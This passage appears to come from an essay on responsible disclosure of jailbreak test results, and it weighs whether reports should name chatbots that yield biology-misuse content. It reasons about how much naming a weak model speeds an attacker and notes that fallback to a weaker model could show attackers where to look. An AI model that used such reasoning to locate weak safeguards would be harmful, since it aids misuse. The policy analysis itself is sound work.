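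In a hypothetical set of 14 models, an expert needs ten minutes to break the weakest and seven hours for each of the others. AISI reported roughly these two times for biology. An attacker with that skill who spends ten minutes on each model will find the weak one within 140 minutes, so a newspaper that names it saves him a couple of hours at most. Naming it would help a less skilled attacker more, since he might otherwise need days or give up. Someone who already has a prompt from a forum may need less than an hour to check all 14 models.

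Naming a model benefits the public indirectly, because buyers may avoid it, officials may ask questions and the developer may be embarrassed into acting. The six cases contain little evidence about how well this works. Google's newest models refuse the request that produced the 8,000 words, but nothing shows that publicity was the reason. The company in Relman's case added safeguards even though no one had publicly named it.

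If a report names a model, it should give the exact version. The broadcaster reported that GPT-5 refused every time, but also that ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5 mini once they had used up their message allowance. Attackers could learn from this where to find the weaker model. A hospital could also learn that the flagship's good record didn't cover the whole product, which OpenAI had little reason to advertise. Publishing this was probably right, since heavy ChatGPT users would have encountered the switch anyway. A report that named only "ChatGPT" would have given a misleading impression of GPT-5 and been less useful to buyers.

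It also matters which developers are missing from a report. The Shanghai laboratory develops its own models under the name Intern, and none of them is among the 14 it attacked. It may have left them out for practical reasons, but a developer that publishes its rivals' failure rates should publish its own. The New York Times article covers three companies partly because scientists happened to share conversations with those companies' chatbots, so a company's absence from the article is not evidence that its models are safe.

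Waiting for a repair before naming a hosted model makes sense, but waiting does much less good for gpt-oss-120b or an open-weight version of Kimi. Whether to name an open-weight model should depend on what attackers already know, and they learn almost nothing from hearing that another one is vulnerable to common jailbreaks.

None of these arguments supports keeping a company's name secret forever. Relman tested the chatbot in summer 2025. If his contract had let him name the company after 12 months, the period the Forum gives as an example, he could have done so by now without naming the pathogen.
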